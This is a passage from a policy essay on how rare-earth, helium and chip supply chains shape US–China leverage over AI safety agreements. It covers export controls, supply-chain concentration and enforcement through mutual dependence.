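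The same thing could happen to rules meant to make AI safer. Suppose the United States and its allies agreed to deny chips to any country that refused inspections of its data centres. China could respond by withholding heavy rare earths from one of the allies, as it did to Japan in 2026. That ally alone would suffer the shortage, while every country would benefit from safer AI, so the ally would have a strong reason to drop out of the agreement.

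Some proposals overlook who controls the materials. *Toward a Global Regime* suggests that a chipmaker that broke its production quota could lose access to inputs such as rare earths. For heavy rare earths, that penalty would need China's cooperation, so other countries could hardly use it against a Chinese chipmaker.

This power to resist has limits. Washington imposed its rule on overseas data centres in November 2026 despite the risk to its mineral supplies. The leverage also matters much less if China wants the agreement. Barnett expects any lasting restraint on AI to start with a deal between the United States and China, and in that case neither country would be forcing rules on the other.

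### Slower chip production, whatever the safety case

A shortage could also slow AI by reducing the supply of new chips, but it would be a poor substitute for a policy, even for people who want slower progress. It would affect careful and reckless developers alike, and its timing would depend on wars or trade disputes rather than on how dangerous AI was.

A halt in chip production would leave existing chips running. If the world has 20 million AI chips and adds 10 million a year, a complete three-month halt would prevent 2.5 million from being made, an eighth of the number already installed. A company with a large data centre could keep training, and its lead over newcomers might grow. A legal limit on the size of training runs, by contrast, would apply to both old and new chips.

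There is little evidence so far that the helium shortage or the rare-earth curbs have caused any slowdown. In a worse shortage, chipmakers would probably protect their AI products and first cut the supply of chips for cars, phones and hospital equipment, which is close to the opposite of what a safety regulator would choose.

A shortage could matter more by changing who gets chips. China already gets most of Russia's helium and now keeps its own. If American supply had failed along with Qatar's, Chinese fabs might have kept running while those in Taiwan and South Korea slowed down. The US government might then have felt more pressure to speed up its own AI projects and been less willing to restrain them.

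### Do separate supply chains undermine compute governance?

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying chips to China would increase its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. They thought building one would be extremely difficult, but that over time such a supply chain could reduce governments' ability to govern AI through computing power. China has since extended its production of high-purity gases and discouraged its companies from relying on Nvidia. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation.

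It is less clear how close China is to succeeding. Ansari cites one assessment that puts China's chipmaking generations behind in areas such as EUV lithography, and another that finds its chips approaching recent Western designs. Both could be partly right, because a country can design a good chip and still struggle to make it in large numbers.

Barnett wants governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated and calls this concentration "a governance asset". Governments can mostly avoid a conflict between this goal and the effort to find new sources of materials. A gallium plant in Australia or a dysprosium refinery in Texas weakens China's ability to resist chip controls without adding advanced fabs or helping anyone make AI chips in secret. The danger for compute governance is the spread of fabs, EUV machines, advanced packaging and HBM production.

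Chip controls have probably done more than mineral controls to push China towards building its own fabs. Mineral controls mainly push the United States and its allies to build refineries, although a government worried about all foreign supplies may subsidise domestic fabs as well.

Some governance might still be possible after a complete split into two blocs. If each bloc had half the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would be 5,000. Akimitsu notes that dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, which in this case is two. Two governments could still count the chips made in their own fabs and agree on limits. A world with ten independent producers would be much harder to govern. Even with two blocs, though, the United States could no longer impose limits on China by withholding chips, and each side would have to trust or inspect factories whose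 suppliers it no longer knew.

### Keep them apart, trade them, or build on them?

People who want to keep chip controls out of mineral talks worry that bargaining over the controls would make them less credible as security measures. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, warns that the spread of export controls is mixing trade with national security and could bring the two into conflict. If Washington relaxes a chip rule to get magnets, other governments may conclude that its security rules are negotiable. They would then have less reason to believe that a later limit on AI was about safety.

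The concessions also differ in how long they last. An exported AI chip works for years, but an ordinary Chinese licence covers a single shipment, and Beijing can refuse the next one. The United States could therefore make a lasting concession and soon face the same demand again.

Supporters of trading reply that refusing to bargain doesn't remove China's leverage. Legal scholar Zhang (2025) argues that China's dominance in rare earths won't erode easily and that American policymakers should accept this soon. A car factory without magnets has to stop right away, while the harm from selling a weaker chip is uncertain and may come later. This argument is strongest for older chips and for rules with little effect on AI.

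Even officials who favoured easing chip export controls in exchange for rare earths have wanted to withhold some chips. During the June 2025 talks, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that American export controls would ease and rare earths would be "released in volume", according to Straight Arrow News' *China holds the cards with rare earth minerals*. He later said he did not mean the highest-end Nvidia chips. The disagreement is often about which chips to withhold, and that limit has changed. Six months after Hassett's first remarks, Washington agreed to sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the chips it had previously allowed.

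Others think this dependence could help enforce an AI agreement, because the United States and China could each punish a broken promise by imposing large costs on the other. *Toward a Global Regime* likewise expects enforcement to rely heavily on how much chip companies in different countries need one another. The Busan truce shows that the two governments can suspend rules in parallel and extend the suspensions to the same date. Barnett suggests starting with a modest step, such as sharing the locations of major AI data centres, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

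Withholding minerals or chips could take months to affect an AI company that already had its hardware, so a forbidden training run might finish first. The threat of a cutoff could still deter a government from planning such a run, but only if inspectors were likely to discover it. A trade truce that both sides renew for two months at a time is also a weak basis for an agreement that would have to last for years.

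Meanwhile, each country is trying to end the dependence on the other that would make its promise credible. Camba expects new refineries to weaken China's control of rare earths by the early 2030s, and Ansari estimates that chipmaking will cease to be concentrated in 2032 at the earliest. If both are roughly right, an agreement enforced through mutual dependence would need another means of enforcement within about six years.
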